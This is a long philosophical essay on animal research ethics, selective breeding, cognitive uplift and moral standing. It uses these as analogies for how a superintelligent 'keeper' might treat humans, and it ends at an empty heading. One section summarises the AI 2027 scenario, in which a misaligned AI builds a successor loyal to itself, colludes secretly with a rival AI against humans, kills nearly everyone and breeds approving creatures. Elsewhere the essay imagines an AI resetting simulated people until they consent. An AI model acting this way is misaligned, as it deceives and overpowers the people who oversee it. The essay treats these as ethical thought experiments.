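The Nuremberg Code protects people partly by sending researchers to animals first, since its third point requires them to base human experiments on the results of animal ones. Most countries' rules for animal research draw on three aims that the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959:

- **Replacement:** use cells, computer models or other insentient material instead of animals where possible.
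- **Reduction:** use no more animals than the experiment needs.
- **Refinement:** cause the animals as little pain and distress as possible.

A laboratory testing a drug might begin with cultured liver cells, then use 20 rats instead of 50 because a better statistical design makes 20 enough, and give the rats painkillers, all without anyone considering whether the rats would rather not take part.

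The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) describes the justification for animal research as partly utilitarian, because it depends on the benefits outweighing the harms. Suppose an experiment would kill 100 monkeys and have a 1 percent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 100,000 people. On average it would save 1,000 people. Even someone who valued a monkey's life as highly as a person's could therefore approve it, but no ethics committee would approve the same experiment on 100 human infants.

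| Subject | Can give informed consent? | Can suffer? | May researchers do serious harm for others' benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | No, though an adult can accept some risk |
| Human infant | No | Yes | No |
| Chimpanzee | No | Yes | Under the 2011 criteria, only if nothing else would work |
| Mouse | No | Yes | Yes, if the expected benefit is large enough |

An infant gets more protection than a chimpanzee, though neither can consent and both can suffer. Most infants will grow up to make their own decisions, but the rules equally protect those who never will, which leaves species as the explanation for the difference.

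The philosopher Carl Cohen defended this distinction in 1986. He argued that rights belong to humans as a kind, because humans can normally make and answer moral claims, even if a particular human can't. Peter Singer replies that how we treat individuals should depend on their own interests. He asks whether experimenters would use an orphaned infant with severe brain damage, and if not, why they use animals that are more aware of what is happening to them.

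If a superintelligence followed a rule that protected only its own kind, it could treat humans as laboratories treat mice. Cohen's version of the rule would protect humans, because we make moral claims, unless the superintelligence instead based protection on an ability that only it had.

### The end of chimpanzee experiments

In the United States, chimpanzees gained much more protection, though this reasoning did not change. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, planned to move a colony from Alamogordo, New Mexico, where nobody could do invasive research on them, to a Texas centre where researchers could. Animal rights groups and some primate experts protested, three senators asked for an inquiry, and NIH commissioned the 2011 report. American laboratories then had 937 chimpanzees available for research, 612 of them supported by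 the government.

The committee recommended that NIH fund medical research on chimpanzees only if it met three criteria:

- No other suitable model exists.
- Researchers couldn't ethically do the work on people.
- Giving it up would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

Behavioural and genetic research on chimpanzees had to offer insights that were unavailable by other means, and researchers could use only "acquiescent" animals and minimally invasive methods. In both kinds of research, the chimpanzees had to live in suitable physical and social surroundings.

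By these standards, the committee found most current medical use of chimpanzees unnecessary. It allowed a possible exception for a few antibody treatments already in development and split evenly over whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine would require chimpanzees.

NIH accepted the criteria. In 2013 it retired about 310 chimpanzees and kept 50 in reserve, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Last of NIH Chimpanzees to Be Retired*. Only one proposal to use the 50 followed, and it never went ahead. In June 2015, the US Fish and Wildlife Service classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers needed a permit for any work that might harm the animals. That November, NIH (2015) gave up the reserve colony. Its director, Francis Collins, cited the permit rule and the fall in demand, and added that NIH would continue to support research with other primates.

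Retiring the chimpanzees took much longer. Scientific American's *NIH Will Curb Research on Chimps* reported in 2013 that sanctuaries had room for only 150 chimpanzees and that NIH was close to a $30 million legal limit on spending for them. NIH later kept some animals at Alamogordo because it considered them too frail to travel, but changed its mind when their long-time carers were about to retire. KIOS's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025) describes how 21 of them were moved to the federal sanctuary in Louisiana. One, Patricia, died on the way, probably from the anaesthetic. Two males in their fifties, Al and Kamaka, had been born in the wild but apparently never lived with females in captivity until they arrived.

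In November 2026, NIH announced that it would start moving its last group of research chimpanzees from Bastrop, Texas, in early 2027. VICE's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* reports that the group has 33 chimps.

The 2011 criteria protected chimpanzees mainly because cell cultures, modified mice and other methods had become good enough to replace them. The criteria did not give the animals a right to refuse serious harm, and the committee warned that a new disease might make chimpanzees necessary again. A superintelligence following the same rules might stop experimenting on humans once it could model them well, and start again whenever its models failed.

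### Whether an animal can say no

In a 2020 paper, *A Belmont Report for Animals?*, the physician Hope Ferdowsian and her colleagues proposed applying the commission's principles to animals. Researchers would treat an animal's inability to consent as a vulnerability that calls for extra protection, as they do with a child. They would also take its dissent seriously, which it can show by struggling, hiding or refusing to enter the testing room, even though it can't explain its reasons.

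Requiring researchers to respect dissent would end most harmful animal research, because animals generally resist pain. Animals also resist treatment that would help them, but so do small children, and the Belmont Report already makes an exception for such cases. A harder problem is that animals can stop resisting without becoming willing. In 1967, the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks often made no attempt to avoid later shocks, even when they could have escaped by jumping a barrier. A researcher who watched only for dissent might have concluded that those dogs didn't mind the shocks.

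### A mouse society kept to see what would happen

Some experiments harm their subjects without doing anything to them that they could resist. In July 1968, John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice in an enclosure they couldn't leave, which was about 2.6 metres square and which he called Universe 25. He gave them unlimited food and water, kept out predators, guarded against disease, and provided 256 nest boxes, enough for 3,840 mice.

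The population doubled about every 55 days at first, then grew more slowly, and reached 2,200 after 560 days. By then the society was breaking down. Males that had failed to find a place in it gathered on the open floor and attacked one another. Mothers abandoned or wounded their young. Other males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", neither fought nor courted, and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming themselves. No mouse born after about day 600 survived. In March 1972 there were 122 left, all past breeding age, and Calhoun calculated that the last male would die in May 1973.

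Many people took Universe 25 as a warning about human overpopulation, and Calhoun encouraged the comparison by quoting the Book of Revelation in his account. But the population stopped growing when the nest boxes were only 57 percent full. Calhoun blamed an excess of unwanted contact and a shortage of social roles for young mice. Mice that he and a colleague moved to uncrowded enclosures still failed to form a normal society, which suggests that the damage came from how they had grown up.

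The psychologist Jonathan Freedman tested crowding on people in the 1970s and found little harm, though his volunteers spent only hours in packed rooms and could go home afterwards. Universe 25 was a single mouse colony descended from eight founders, with no comparison colony that mice could leave, so its results can't be used to separate the effects of crowding from those of inbreeding or confinement. They are also very weak evidence about humans.

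A superintelligence could put a human society in the same position without hurting anyone directly. It would supply food and a wall, and any harm would come from the residents themselves. Refinement, in the usual sense of making painful procedures gentler, would do little for them because the experiment contains no such procedure. The Belmont commission, which dealt with research on humans, explicitly declined to make policy on social experiments and left the problem to a later body.

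### Consent to a study beyond human understanding

People can consent to a study without understanding all of it. Volunteers in drug trials rarely know much immunology, but they can understand that they may get a fever and that they are free to say no. The commission thought a reasonable volunteer could agree to a procedure that perhaps nobody fully understood, as long as the volunteer knew this.

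Suppose a superintelligence wanted to keep people awake for a night to measure a property of their brains that only it could understand. If the only risk were tiredness, they could validly consent. They couldn't validly consent if the experiment put at risk something humans have no concept of. A chimpanzee is in this position when a researcher infects it with hepatitis, because it can object to the needle but can't weigh the chance of liver disease in 20 years.

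For subjects who can't understand the risks, the commission relied on a third party who could. No human could fill that role under a superintelligence. Another AI might, but if the keeper had built or controlled it, the subjects would have little reason to trust it.

Making the consent voluntary would be harder still. Kept people would resemble prisoners. The commission found it difficult to decide whether prisoners should be allowed to take part in research, because barring them denies them a choice and admitting them exposes them to pressure. A keeper could promise to feed and house everyone whatever they answered, but nobody could hold it to the promise. If the keeper could also predict which words would persuade each person, their agreement would be poor evidence of what they wanted.

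People who couldn't give valid consent could still refuse, and a keeper could honour their refusal. But refusal protects only those who know what is happening. The men at Tuskegee could not refuse the study because the doctors had told them it was medical care. The commission allowed researchers to hide part of a study only if the science required it, any hidden risks were minimal, and they had a suitable plan to tell the subjects afterwards. A hidden reserve that lasted for generations would fail the last condition, since most of its subjects would die before anyone told them.

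### Withholding a cure

Doctors sometimes withhold a treatment legitimately. In a typical vaccine trial, half of the volunteers get a dummy injection, which is acceptable only while experts honestly disagree about whether the vaccine works. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman named this state of disagreement "clinical equipoise" in 1987.

If a superintelligence already knew its cure worked, it could learn from a control group only how people fare without the cure. The Tuskegee doctors wanted to find out the same thing about men with syphilis.

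The rules for animal experiments might still allow a study that lets people die. Suppose a disease kills 5 percent of untreated patients, and the keeper leaves 2,000 people untreated, so 100 die. The data have a one in a thousand chance of preventing a later epidemic that would kill ten million people, so on average the study saves 10,000 lives. If the keeper expected its civilisation to last for millions of years, it could produce a favourable calculation like this for almost any experiment.

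Under the Belmont rules, benefits to others can justify a risk only if researchers protect the subjects' rights, and no benefit justifies brutal or inhumane treatment. The keeper would need volunteers who knew that a cure existed and agreed to go without it. It would also have to show that it couldn't learn the same thing from old medical records, which describe millions of people who fell ill before there was a cure.

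If there were only enough of the cure for half the patients, a lottery would be fair, and those who lost it would form a control group without anyone withholding the cure to get data. But a superintelligence would rarely run short of medicine. If it had the cure and withheld it to get data, it could not defend itself as defenders of the Tuskegee study did, by arguing that it hadn't caused the lack of treatment and was only making use of it.

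### Simulated subjects

Computer simulations are a standard replacement for animals in experiments, and the 2011 committee wanted researchers to consider them before using chimpanzees. A simulated liver feels nothing, but a simulation of a grieving woman accurate enough to predict everything she would say and do might feel grief too.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious simulations "mind crime". He imagines a machine that creates trillions of them to learn about human psychology. It exposes them to various conditions and destroys them when they are no longer useful, as laboratories kill rats at the end of an experiment. This would happen inside a computer, so people outside might never notice.

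Philosophers disagree about whether a simulation could be conscious. John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Others hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of, so a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would be conscious too. There is no accepted test for which view is right. But even a small chance that simulations are conscious matters if there are many simulated people. A keeper that ran a million simulations of a town of 10,000 people would have ten billion simulated subjects. If there were a 1 percent chance that they were conscious, the expected number of conscious subjects would be 100 million.

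In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a cautious way to deal with this uncertainty. Programmers would look for a test that could show that some computations are definitely not people, and an AI would run only those. The test could fail to clear some computations that are not people, as long as it never cleared one that is. But it would probably rule out the most detailed simulations, from which a keeper could learn the most about humans.

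If simulated people do count, the rules about consent apply to them as well. A woman might agree to let the keeper scan her and run painful experiments on the copy. The copy would remember agreeing, but she should have the right to withdraw because the copy is the one who would feel the pain. If the copy asked to stop, the keeper could pause her and store her unharmed, which no laboratory can do for a rat. The keeper could also repeatedly reset her to the moment before she refused and reword the request until she agreed.

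## Breeding, redesign and uplift

A keeper could produce people who agreed to its requests the first time, instead of rewording the requests until they agreed. It could choose who had children, edit embryos or alter adult brains until the population suited it. People have changed animals for thousands of years by choosing which ones breed, often without planning to. A farmer who eats the ram that charges him and breeds from the gentle one is selecting for tameness.

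### The Russian foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia to repeat this process quickly. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. His team let a fox breed only if it acted friendly toward the experimenter, for example by whining and wagging its tail. About 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females in each generation qualified. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after Belyaev's death, also worked with a line bred for aggression.

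A standard formula in genetics, the breeder's equation, shows why such strict selection works fast:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, *h*² is the heritable share of the variation in the trait, and *R* is how far the average moves in the next generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females together average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Trut put the heritable share at about 35 percent, so each generation would move by 0.6 standard deviations. After ten generations, the average fox would be tamer than virtually all the founders, provided the useful genetic variation didn't run out. Foxes can breed at one year old, but a human generation takes about 25 years, so a keeper that selected humans as strictly, for a trait as heritable, would need about 250 years, or much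 less if it edited embryos.

Within several generations, the foxes sought out people instead of fearing or attacking them, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Their stress-hormone system became less active, and they mated more often and outside the usual season. Shorter legs and snouts, floppy ears and curly tails also appeared, although nobody had selected for them.

The experiment became famous as evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of features that supposedly appears whenever animals become tame. Later work has weakened that claim. According to *Being a Dog*, the founding foxes came from a Canadian farmed population that breeders had selected for docility over more than 50 generations. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island, where breeders had favoured foxes with beautiful fur that would reproduce in captivity. Some of the features may therefore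 have been in the population before Belyaev started. Trut's 1999 figures are also less striking than the popular story. Curled tails rose from 0.8 to 9.4 percent of foxes, but floppy ears only from 0.17 to 0.23 percent.

Other species fit the syndrome poorly. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals have only some of the features, and that dogs, which have all of them, are close relatives of foxes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the common changes to disrupted breeding in captivity, for example because animals no longer compete for mates or choose them. If that is right, a keeper could change humans unintentionally by arranging their marriages and removing the dangers they used to face.

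These critics dispute what else changes when animals become tame, but they don't dispute that a keeper that controls breeding can make a fearful population friendly within a few decades. It can do this without frightening or hurting any of the animals, because it only has to stop the more fearful ones from having young.

### What the keeper likes and what the animal needs

Breeding animals to suit a keeper's taste can harm them. Many people like dogs with flat faces, but flat-faced breeds such as bulldogs and pugs often struggle to breathe. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams reported in 2010 that more than 80 percent of bulldog and French bulldog litters in Britain needed a caesarean. The gene variant that folds a Scottish Fold cat's ears also damages cartilage elsewhere in its body, which causes painful joint disease. Most owners love these animals, and the illness is a side effect of the look they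 chose.

A keeper could also breed out the abilities that make captivity hard to bear. Domesticated animals often have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and some researchers think their poorer hearing and eyesight help them tolerate stress because they notice less of it. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson discussed hens that are blind from birth and seem to cope better with crowding than hens that can see. A farmer who switched to blind hens would reduce suffering without giving any bird more room. Many people find this disturbing, even if they can't identify any hen that is worse off. Similarly, if humans longed to cross the border, their keeper could move it or breed people who didn't care what lay beyond it.

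### Corgis in the office

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a superintelligence redesigns humans for its own satisfaction. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese rival. The "race" ending, one of two, begins when a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a system called Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. Agent-4 designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The American and Chinese systems later make a secret bargain against humans and merge into a single AI, Consensus-1.

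For a while people live well, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. But the robot economy needs their land. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival.

In the AI 2027 scenario, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035. Among them live bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in something like offices, look at readouts of what is going on, and excitedly approve of all of it, which satisfies some of the drives of the AI Agent-4. The scenario's account of training helps explain those drives, since Agent-4 started as a copy of a system that had learned to do whatever looked good to its human overseers. If Agent-4 ended up wanting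 approval for its own sake, real humans would be a poor source of it, because they sometimes disapprove. Nate Soares similarly predicted that an AI that cared about something like humans would probably build an improved copy.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors offer the scenario as one possible future and say they aren't particularly attached to its details. They compare predicting the strategy of such systems to predicting a much stronger player's chess moves. The office creatures are therefore a guess about one possible result of training. They are still a useful illustration, because their lives contain almost nothing that people fear from a cruel keeper.

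### Whether humanity has survived

No one alive in 2029 has survived in that ending, on either of the main theories of personal identity. On one theory, which goes back to John Locke, a person continues as long as memory and consciousness connect earlier and later stages of a life. On the other, a person is a living human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. The office creatures have neither the victims' memories nor their bodies. A scan that is never run is not a surviving person on either theory. If Consensus-1 ran one, a follower of Locke could say that the person had woken up, while the other side would say that the person died in 2030 and a copy now remembers their life.

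It is harder to say whether the species has survived. Many biologists class dogs and wolves as one species, so in a sense wolves live on in corgis. But if the last wolf died, few conservationists would think corgis made up for the loss. Breeders favoured corgis' short legs, which come from an extra copy of a growth gene, because low dogs were good at driving cattle. Many corgis also carry a related copy that raises the risk of damaged spinal discs. Corgis continue the wolf's line, but in bodies bred to suit people. If Consensus-1 made its creatures from human DNA, they would continue the human line in the same way.

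A keeper could produce the same creatures without killing anyone, by making each generation slightly more approving than its parents and letting everyone live out a natural life. After 40 generations the offices would be just as full and their occupants just as cheerful, and all parents would have recognised their children. This version avoids the mass killing, which is the worst thing in the race ending. It would still be wrong because the keeper would have decided what people became, and the last generation could no longer want anything else.

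The creatures themselves may have nothing to complain about. Assuming they are conscious, their lives may be better than most human lives if a good life consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants. A creature also couldn't say that it would have been better off as a human, because the keeper would then have made someone else. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it applies to breeding too, since a bulldog with healthy lungs would have been a different dog.

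In *All Together Now*, Dvorsky (2021) nevertheless thinks that making such creatures wrongs them. He imagines "happy slaves", animals engineered to do dangerous or demeaning work and to be unable to recognize it as dangerous or demeaning. He would outlaw any change meant to stop a sentient being from participating fully in society. Alasdair Cochrane takes a similar view of a slave raised to want only to serve. The creatures' approval can't settle whether they are wronged, because their keeper built them to approve, and they would have approved just as much if it had treated them badly.

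### The argument for a duty to uplift

Dvorsky would change animals in the opposite direction. To *uplift* a less capable being is to raise its mental abilities towards those of the more capable party, and he argues that humans will owe this to great apes, dolphins and elephants once the technology exists. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls thinks they would make the worst-off position as good as possible, because any of them might end up in it.

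Dvorsky adds that the choosers shouldn't know their species either. Someone who might turn out to be a chimpanzee in a civilisation run by humans would want a way out of that position, so the choosers would demand uplift for the apes. A society that gave enhancement only to humans would distribute it unjustly. He sees an early version of uplift in the Great Ape Trust in Iowa, which moved eight bonobos into an 18-room building in 2005. The bonobos had a kitchen, vending machines and touchscreens with more than 250 symbols, and could use a camera to decide which visitors to let in.

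In *Should we enhance animals?*, the bioethicist Chan argues that if humans can have a moral obligation to enhance one another, they can also have one to enhance animals. Suppose doctors learn that a human baby will be born with the mental abilities of a chimpanzee, and that a safe treatment would raise them to the human level. Most people would think the baby should get the treatment but would see no duty to give it to a baby chimpanzee, and they need a reason for the difference.

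One reason is that the human child will grow up among people who talk, read and make plans, and will miss most of this, while a young chimpanzee will miss nothing that the chimpanzees around it have. This is a good reply for apes in a forest, but it is weaker for apes whose forest survives only if humans vote to protect it, because the apes can't take part in that decision.

Magaña and Paez start from that dependence. They argue for a duty to give animals political agency, though stronger duties could outweigh it. Magaña defines political agency as the ability to use the means of participation that large democracies offer. Without it, animals can't say what they want, organise, or dismiss a representative who serves them badly. Suppose a government plans a road through elephant habitat and appoints a lawyer to speak for the elephants. She may be conscientious and still be wrong about what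 matters to them, and they have no way to tell her.

Others would change institutions instead of animals. In *Realizing Interspecies Democracy*, Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon (2026) treat democratic theory's focus on humans as the problem and ask what an interspecies democracy would need. Such institutions could respond to the preferences animals already show by where they go and what they avoid. That would work for planning a road, but animals can't show a view about next year's budget this way.

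### Who would judge the result

No animal can consent to uplift, because understanding the offer would require abilities it lacks. Dvorsky answers that we can infer consent from Rawls's thought experiment. But the chooser in that experiment is a free and rational planner, so it already has the kind of mind uplift would produce. The argument shows that someone with a humanlike mind would choose to keep it if they might otherwise become an ape, but it provides little evidence of what an ape would choose.

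He also suggests "uplift sampling", in which scientists would uplift a few animals and ask them whether the change was good. An uplifted chimpanzee that remembered its earlier life would know more about both lives than any human does, but it would judge the change with its new mind. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire, and that all your friends who have done it say they love it and you can't understand until you try. Their reports are sincere, but becoming a vampire may have given them the tastes that make them love it. The chimpanzees would also have had no chance to refuse a risky experiment.

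Even a successful uplift could destroy a good life. A chimpanzee has friendships, rivalries and skills that fit its body and its group, and an uplifted one might find its mother dull and the forest frightening. Dvorsky accepts it would be practically a new person, but he thinks continuous memory would preserve its sense of self, as it does for an adult who remembers childhood. But children grow up among adults who were once children themselves, while an uplifted chimpanzee would have few companions like itself, and perhaps none.

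The deepest objection to uplift is that it takes the stronger party's mind as the standard. Dvorsky writes that we can think of great apes as disabled humans, which treats their difference from us as a defect. He says his standard is intelligence, not humanity, and denies that he aims to turn animals into people. Yet his measures of success, such as taking part in politics, are things humans already do well, and nobody proposes giving humans a dog's sense of smell. *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?* makes a related point about experiments that put human cells into animal brains. It calls the assumption that human neural matter would improve the animal an extreme form of "anthropocentric arrogance".

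First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012) asks how uplift would benefit the animals, and quotes an article that calls it "a kind of enlightened domestication". The comparison fits in that humans choose what the animal becomes in both cases. But selection for tameness makes an animal easier to control, while a successful uplift would produce one able to object to what had happened to it.

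### Canada's residential schools

Dvorsky's historical example of cultural uplift is the European colonisation of the Americas, including the schools that Indigenous children had to attend. He calls the period traumatic and regrettable, but also asks whether it would have been ethical to let the inhabitants go on living "a Stone Age life". That description is wrong for much of the Americas, and it reflects the same mistake the colonisers made when they took difference for backwardness. The Maya had writing, Andean smiths worked gold and bronze, and the Aztec capital was larger than most European cities of its time.

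Canada shows where that mistake can lead. From the 1880s to the late 1990s, its government funded boarding schools for Indigenous children, most of them run by churches. The stated aim was to civilise the children by separating them from their families. Staff commonly punished children for speaking their own languages. In 1920 Parliament gave officials the power to compel attendance even when parents objected.

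The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, set up under a legal settlement with former pupils, collected more than 6,000 statements and published its findings in 2015. It estimated that at least 150,000 children had passed through the schools, and concluded that the schools were part of a policy of cultural genocide. It identified about 3,200 deaths, but the true number is probably much higher because many records are missing. The government and schools had recorded no name for about a third of the 3,200 children, and no cause of death for about half. In the early 1940s, pupils died at nearly five times the rate of other school-age Canadian children. By the end of 2014, a separate process for claims of sexual or serious physical abuse had resolved almost 31,000 cases and awarded $2.7 billion.

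The schools also failed by their own standard. For decades, many pupils spent half the day on farm work, laundry and other chores that kept the buildings running, and left with little education. Officials were sure they were improving the children, so they had little reason to check, and the parents who could have told them otherwise had no power over the schools.

The comparison between uplift and the attempts to improve Indigenous children concerns what the improvers did. The children had no deficit to correct, since they had the same abilities as any others, whereas a superintelligence would exceed humans in almost every field. It could also run its programme competently, without hunger, tuberculosis or abuse, and perhaps deliver everything it promised.

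But better administration would have answered only some of the complaints against the schools. A well-fed child in a warm dormitory, with kind teachers, would still have lost her language and come home unable to talk to her grandmother. A superintelligence could cut children off from their families more thoroughly than any school, by making children who found their parents' conversation as simple as a toddler's. If parents refused, it might treat their refusal as a symptom of the condition it wanted to cure, as Canadian officials did.

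### An offer people could refuse

Suppose a superintelligence offered humans uplift and promised to leave alone anyone who declined. *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* describes hopes that people will one day upgrade their abilities by connecting their brains directly to computers. Nobody can provide anything close to uplift today, but the conditions for choosing it freely don't depend on the method.

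One condition is that refusing must leave people in an acceptable position. Dvorsky mentions nearly 80 members of the Nukak, a nomadic people in Colombia, who walked out of the forest in May 2006 and asked to join the "White Family". One of them told reporters that they "could not be happier", and they liked the pots, matches and rice. Dvorsky takes this as evidence that people prefer modern life, though he adds that only time will tell. But disease had killed perhaps half of the Nukak after outsiders reached them in the late 1980s, and armed groups were driving families off their land. They may have liked the rice but also had no safe forest to return to. Humans would be in a similar position if their keeper let them choose only between uplift and a fenced reserve.

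Pressure could also come from other people. Imagine a town of 1,000 where ten people accept uplift. The rest hardly notice. Once 900 have accepted, the hospital uses treatments that only they can understand, the council debates matters the other 100 can't follow, and most of the children have uplifted friends. Each person chose freely, but together their choices have made refusing much harder. A keeper that wanted to protect people's ability to refuse would have to maintain a place where ordinary humans could still run their own affairs.

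People would also need to understand what they were accepting, and Paul's vampire problem applies to them as much as to apes. A keeper could reduce the problem by making changes in small, reversible steps. A woman might accept a better memory for a year and then decide whether to keep it. This is far better than making one large change, but she would make each decision with a mind that the last step had changed, and after enough steps she might think her former self's wishes no longer counted.

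Refusal is harder to respect when parents make it for a child. If they decline uplift for a newborn, the keeper could argue that they are denying the child a benefit and that the change works best early. If it overrules them, it repeats the central act of the residential schools. Waiting until the child can decide would be safer, even if the uplift then worked less well, because a person can accept uplift later but can't recover a childhood among people like herself.

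### When a keeper might not take no for an answer

A keeper might think that some changes are too important to leave to choice. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that people should look for biological ways to make humans more moral, because humans can now wipe out life on Earth and moral education is probably not enough to stop them. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* summarises the case for making this compulsory, which is that the coming catastrophe outweighs the loss of liberty. It replies that real interventions affect particular capacities, and not always in the direction people want. For instance, more empathy may make someone kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliation against others.

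A superintelligence might know the brain well enough to avoid such side effects, but it would also have less need to change anyone. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents only those that would lead to atrocious acts. The paper argues that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) questions whether something can count as moral enhancement if it leaves people unable to choose to try to be good.

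Harris's doubt matters if the aim is to make people better. If the aim is only to stop them from destroying the world, the God Machine could do that without changing their characters. A keeper able to rewrite everyone's brain safely could probably also stop a terrorist from releasing a virus. The argument from catastrophe is therefore a poor reason for such a keeper to override people's refusal to be altered. It is a better reason for humans to do so, because they have no God Machine.

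### Whether uplift would make equals

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asks in Vice's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?* whether we have an obligation to help other species out of their "custodial relationship" with humanity. Uplift might also end a keeper's custody of humans, but only if it changed who held power as well as making humans more intelligent. The article mentions David Brin's science-fiction novels, in which humans live as equals with the animals they have uplifted. Other uplifted species in the novels owe their patrons 100,000 years of service.

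The gap in ability might also return. Suppose, crudely, that a superintelligence is 1,000 times as capable as a human, and that uplift makes people 100 times as capable as they were. The gap falls to a factor of ten. If the superintelligence then doubles its capability every year while the humans stay where they are, the gap is back to 1,000 in less than seven years. To keep up, people would need further upgrades, and if only the superintelligence could supply these, people would depend on it more than before. It could slow their improvement or build in a preference for its company. Those who had refused uplift would be less capable than both the superintelligence and the uplifted humans.

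Magaña and Paez's argument applies to humans with little change, since people who can't follow a superintelligence's decisions can't hold it to account. Uplift could give them that understanding, but their votes would matter only if the superintelligence complied when outvoted. To make humans its equals, the keeper would also have to let them own resources it couldn't take back, alter themselves without its permission, and leave. Each of these freedoms would make them more dangerous to it. A keeper that valued humans only for information or company would have a reason to stop uplifting them well before they became its equals, when they were more interesting to talk to but still couldn't refuse it.

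## Whether greater intelligence gives greater moral standing

A keeper that refused to make humans its equals might say it was only treating them as they treat animals. People who eat pork or approve of experiments on mice often defend themselves by saying that humans are more intelligent than those animals. If that is a good defence, a superintelligence could use it too.

### The consistency argument

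The argument has four steps:

1. Humans may use animals for food, research and display.
2. They may do this because they are far more intelligent than the animals.
3. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than humans.
4. Therefore a superintelligence may use humans for similar purposes.

The third step is true by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first or the second.

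On a weaker version of the argument, humans who use animals couldn't complain if a machine used humans. But the machine could still be doing wrong, just as a burglar who robs another burglar does wrong even if the victim deserves little sympathy. This version also doesn't apply to babies or to people who have always refused to use animals, so it couldn't justify using humans in general.

The step from greater intelligence to permission to experiment is doubtful even when applied only to humans and animals, as Peter Singer's question about experimenting on a brain-damaged infant suggests. A chimpanzee or a pig might do better on some tests of reasoning than people with severe cognitive disabilities, yet hardly anyone thinks scientists may experiment on those people. So greater intelligence alone can't justify experimenting on less intelligent beings. Anyone who defends the use of animals needs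 a different reason, and has to check whether that reason would still protect humans from a superintelligence.

One way out is to deny that humans may use animals. Singer holds that similar interests count equally, whoever has them, so a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a person. This view protects people with severe disabilities, who can suffer like anyone else, and gives a superintelligence no special permission to use humans. But accepting it would mean giving up most livestock farming and much animal research. It also wouldn't rule out every use of humans. If an experiment on a few people would prevent enough suffering elsewhere, equal consideration could favour it, even if only machines benefited.

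Others appeal to a threshold, on which any being that can give reasons for what it does and ask others for theirs has full protection, however clever the beings around it are. Humans meet this threshold. Pigs fall below it, so farming could continue, but people who will never be able to give reasons fall below it too. Defenders could lower the threshold to something these people can do, such as recognising a parent, but then pigs and dogs would probably pass. They could also say that we often can't tell how much a silent person understands, and should assume the most. That is sensible in a hospital, but the same reasoning would apply to pigs, since we often can't tell how much they understand either.

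Basing moral standing on species membership covers every human, but if each species may favour its own members, a machine may favour machines. Carl Cohen's rule that rights belong to humans as a kind would require the machine to respect human rights, but it bases one person's protection on what other people can do. It also seems to deny rights to an exceptional member of another species. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) points out that scientists would probably test cognitive enhancement on other primates before offering it to people. An ape that gained abilities like a person's in those tests could have a person's rights, including a right against further experiments.

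The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, emphasises relationships in her account of moral standing. She argues that because her daughter is someone's child, anyone who treats her as less than a person also wrongs the people who care for her. Relationships explain why parents may feed their own child before a stranger's better than they explain why nobody may experiment on an orphan whom no one visits. Kittay can reply that every human is some mother's child, but having a mother does not distinguish humans from pigs. If obligations depend on relationships, a superintelligence might owe something to its builders, or to people it talked to every day, and very little to everyone else.

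| Way out | Protects people with severe cognitive disabilities? | Lets humans go on using animals? | Protects humans from a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny that humans may use animals | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, except perhaps when the stakes are very high |
| Threshold at giving reasons | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, if there is no higher threshold |
| Each species may favour its own | Yes, from other humans | Yes | No |
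| Cohen's rule about human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the rule is hard to justify |
| Relationships | Yes, if someone cares for them | Yes, except animals that people care for | Only people it has ties with |

Giving up the use of animals offers humans the most reliable protection, because it doesn't depend on how they rank against anyone else. But most people eat meat, and if they want to keep doing so, their best defence is probably to argue that all beings above some threshold of intelligence have equal moral standing. That defence would fail if there were a higher threshold that humans didn't meet.

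### The Meta-Golden Rule

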